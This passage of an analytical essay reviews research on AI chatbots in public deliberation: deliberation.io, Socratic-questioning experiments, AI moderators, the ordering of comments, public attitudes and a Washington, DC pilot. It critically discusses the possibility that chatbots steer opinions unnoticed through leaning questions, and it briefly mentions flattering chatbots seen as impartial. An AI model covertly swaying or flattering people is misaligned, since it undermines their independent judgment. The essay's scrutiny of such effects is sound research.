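The team tests most of these ideas on deliberation.io. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025), which Tsai co-wrote, describes the platform as a set of modules that an organizer can combine without writing code. Some modules resemble an ordinary survey, with background text, rating scales and comment boxes. The Socratic module asks participants questions about the opinion they have just given. "Face of the Crowd" shows them how everyone else answered, and a voting module lets them rate one another's comments by vote. The organizer arranges the modules on a series of pages and sends out a link.

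Pei and colleagues report an experiment with Face of the Crowd on whether the military should be used against peaceful protest. Seeing the spread of opinion increased cross-party agreement on protecting protesters and made people more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives. Enríquez and colleagues think such displays work by correcting false beliefs about what other people want. If so, they will help most where people already agree without knowing it, since an accurate chart of an issue that divides the public would show people that division.

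### A workshop on climate technology

In 2025 MIT GOV/LAB ran a deliberation.io workshop in Mechelen, Belgium, at TICTeC, an annual civic technology conference. Participants entered a fictional scenario about a new climate technology with unclear long-term effects, and spoke with a scientist from "the future". They rated their support for the technology, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked them to reflect on their first comments. They could then change their rating and post comments for others to upvote. Afterward they discussed the exercise in small groups.

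The participants started with diverse views, but after the chatbot's questions the whole group had become more cautious and more opposed to the technology. The lab also reported a different result from its early pilots, in which AI-assisted reasoning moved opinions toward the center. Suppose three people rate a technology at +4, +1 and −2. If each of them drops two points, the average falls but they are as far apart as before. If each instead moves halfway to zero, their opinions have moderated, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from six points to three.

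MIT GOV/LAB took the workshop as a sign that chatbots can affect opinions. This one may have done so, for instance by asking mostly about what could go wrong. But the scenario, with its risky invention and visitor from the future, might have made people cautious even without a chatbot. Or people may have thought for a few more minutes and decided they didn't like the risk. Everyone went through the same scenario and the same kind of questioning, so the result fits all three explanations.

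Some participants wanted a more emotionally compelling character than the scientist, perhaps a future relative. That would have made the exercise more moving but its result even harder to interpret.

A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would randomly give half the participants a scenario in which the technology turns out well and half one in which it turns out badly. After their first rating, some people in each half would just wait, some would answer written questions, some would get the same questions from a neutral chatbot, and some would get a chatbot whose questions leaned for or against the technology. If opinions shifted in line with the scenario regardless of what people did next, the scenario would be responsible. If the written questions changed opinions as much as the neutral chatbot did, reflection would be enough to explain the change. If opinions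 shifted in the direction the chatbot's questions leaned, the chatbot would be persuading people, even if it never stated an opinion.

### The Socratic chatbot

The team's main experiments on the Socratic chatbot include some of these comparisons. Braley (2025) registered a plan in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* to recruit 1,500 people to debate whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The plan divided them into five groups of 300.

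| Group | What participants did | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered a chatbot's open-ended questions about their argument | The chatbot itself |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Whether writing down a view is enough |
| Emotion regulation | Talked with a chatbot about their feelings on the issue | Whether calming down is enough |
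| Grammar correction | Got a chatbot's help with wording only | Whether contact with an AI is enough |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes | Whether a pause is enough |

José Ramón Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, reported the results in *Beyond argumentation* (2025), which covers two experiments with 5,000 participants in all. In the first, the Socratic chatbot moderated extreme positions on the gun question more than reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction did. The second compared it with grammar correction alone, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID. People with extreme positions again moderated them. They also gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The donations are useful evidence because they cost money, unlike moving a slider toward the middle.

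The size of the effect is harder to judge. Enríquez gives no figure in the abstract of the paper, which he released in full in October 2025, and Pei and colleagues call the effects "substantial" but show them only on a chart. In Braley's plan for the first experiment, the team expected that 1,500 people would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who compromised, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. The registry dates the plan to February 26, 2025, and the start of the intervention to February 6, so some data collection may have come before the plan.

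Tsai's one-sentence summary at the panel leaves out several limits. The effect was largest on abortion, where supporters of the two parties agreed most to begin with. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their opinions, easily swayed by political elites and rarely in contact with the other party. This could mean that the chatbot helps people who have never had to think an issue through, or that it sways people who are easily persuaded. A month later the effects had partly faded, and they had hardly spread to other issues. Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as with the alternatives, which is reassuring, though people can be steered without noticing.

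The chatbot asked people for arguments supporting their own view, but the transcripts suggest that they became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. Some psychologists would have predicted the opposite. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that people reason mainly to defend themselves to others, so when they think alone they collect reasons for what they already believe. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people became less extreme when asked to explain step by step how a policy would work, but not when asked to list reasons for it.

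The wording of the questions may therefore matter a lot. Tsai told Thielman that her team's assistant asks, "Why do you think that?", which is closer to asking for reasons than for an explanation of how a policy works. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs. Some talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Their answers were more thoughtful than those in a standard survey, but explaining their reasoning seemed to polarize their opinions slightly. The evidence therefore supports Tsai's claim well for her team's chatbot on the issues it has covered, but not for every chatbot that asks people to explain their views.

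Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested whether talking to a neutral chatbot would improve a later discussion among people. They recruited Americans to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes, participants either answered a chatbot's questions, wrote answers to similar questions on their own, or watched an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text in groups of three. The final sample was 1,173 people in 391 groups.

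The researchers scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit was clearest in groups whose members disagreed. People who reflected alone got much the same questions, so their groups' lower scores suggest that the back-and-forth with a chatbot helps.

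The same AI model both asked the questions and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to habits it had encouraged, though Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model and against human ratings of 108 messages.

They also found that people who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions before the discussion, while people in the other groups changed theirs after it. For Tsai, who has watched people change their minds in village meetings, this is a mixed result, because participants may arrive more open to one another but don't get to see anyone persuaded.

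### AI moderators

Tsai told Thielman that in her team's pilot research, people were more likely to say a discussion had made them consider new ideas if an AI moderated it. The closest match among the team's papers is *Beyond Moderation* (2025), by Alia Braley, Jiaxin Pei and five colleagues, including Tsai. In that study, an AI drafted statements of consensus between rounds for participants to vote on, then suggested what they should discuss next to build on any agreement. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects.

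The design uses AI-written consensus statements, although Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, who all worked on *Beyond Moderation*, raise doubts about such statements in their 2026 paper. Much of the benefit might come from the new discussion topics rather than the statements. A trial that gave some groups only the topics would test this.

Tsai suggested that AI moderators may help because people see them as impartial. *Beyond Moderation*'s summary of results doesn't address that, but *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) partly tests it. In two preregistered chatroom experiments, a bot looked for arguments that nobody had made and added them to the discussion. This significantly widened the range of arguments, and telling participants that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. If people opened up because they trusted a machine to be neutral, knowing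 it was a machine should have helped. But the experiments measured the range of arguments, not open-mindedness, so they are only weak evidence against Tsai's suggestion. People can also see a chatbot as impartial when it isn't, as they did with the flattering chatbots.

Automated moderation may be cheaper than human moderation. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a Stanford video platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. It manages the speaking queue and agenda for groups of about 8 to 15, and privately nudges quiet members to speak, sometimes suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. They cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts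 in all three groups, and the platform did not require training human moderators. Gelauff and colleagues concede that they have found no online substitute for the camaraderie of coffee breaks and shared meals.

### The order of comments

Tsai's claim about feeling represented almost certainly comes from a pilot by Nuole Chen, Tsai and five others, which Pei and colleagues summarize. The team asked participants for their views on an issue, then showed them other people's comments. One group saw the comments ordered from most to least similar to their own view, another saw the reverse order, and a comparison group saw a random order. Compared with the random order, starting with similar views made people feel better represented and more respected, and more inclined to see the process as legitimate. Pei and colleagues plot these effects but don't state their size or the number of participants.

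The finding makes sense, because a conservative who opens a discussion and reads five progressive comments may conclude that it is meant for other people. Someone who sees a familiar opinion first has less reason to leave, and Tsai's original worry about online discussion was that people would leave.

But reordering comments gives nobody any more influence, so Berliner's worry about window dressing applies. Pei and colleagues also asked whether participants would support a decision that came out of the process, which is the question closest to Tsai's research on why people accept losing. They do not report the answer in their text.

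### Comfort with machines

MIT News cites no study for Tsai's remark that some people are more comfortable with machines. The best evidence on the public's first reaction suggests the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarizing comments or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people, then asked respondents how interested they would be in taking part and how good the process seemed.

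Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and quality ratings were 0.29 points lower. These gaps are about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, so the "AI penalty" is small. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI, or who thought it could have human traits such as a sense of humor, showed little or no penalty. This pattern is compatible with Tsai's claim about "some people".

Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarize and organize arguments, and much less wary of using it to check facts. Many researchers think summarizing and organizing arguments is what AI does best, and Tsai's idea of watching from a distance relies on it.

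None of them had tried the systems they were rating. They might like the systems more after using them, as seems to have happened with the people who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. But people decide whether to attend before they try the system, and the experiments on chatbots include only those who agreed to take part. A city could measure the penalty by mentioning an AI moderator in a random half of its invitations and a human one in the rest, then comparing how many people from each group turn up.

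### The Washington pilot

The city government of Washington, DC, has been using a platform with AI features to ask the public about AI. People who distrust the technology may be the least likely to answer, so the city has particular reason to care who takes part.

According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the work began in March 2025 with discussions of AI in education. The city announced a formal partnership with the two university labs on July 1 and used deliberation.io at a public listening session on July 15. It then kept the platform open online with the central question "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?"

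Four months after the launch, StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* gave no count of participants. Lula Chen, MIT GOV/LAB's research director, told the outlet that most were residents and employees from all eight of the city's wards, with some from Maryland and Virginia. The platform does not verify where people live. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, defended this because he also wants to hear from commuters. This falls far short of the identity checks Tsai called for in 2024, and it means that lobbyists in other states could answer as easily as city residents.

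The Stanford Daily reported that the technology office's main conclusion from the July session was that citizens want AI to facilitate their dealings with government. That may well be true, but the participants had chosen to attend a session about the government's use of AI, and the office that drew the conclusion runs the city's technology.

Miller said the platform had helped officials understand residents' views, but StateScoop reported no decision that had changed as a result. Such a change would be hard to spot because the central question, "how much" support for innovation, is not a proposal that a city can adopt or reject. Miller's office was also considering using the platform for local budgets, where a change would be easier to see.

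Julia Edinger wrote in GovTech's coverage of the launch that the partners would publish a report after the pilot and that wider use would depend on the results. In late 2025 the office was still collecting responses and had set no end date. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page mentions later work in the United States and Ghana but gives no findings from Washington. In 2026, Enríquez and colleagues wrote that parts of AI-assisted deliberation "can work in carefully designed settings" but did not claim that they already work reliably in general use.

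Tsai told Thielman that the pilot would examine whether online platforms complement in-person discussion or replace it. To find out, the city would need to know who came to the July session, who only used the website, and how many of the online-only users would otherwise have gone to a town hall. The platform would have widened participation if most of those users had never been to a town hall, but mainly replaced in-person attendance if they were regulars.
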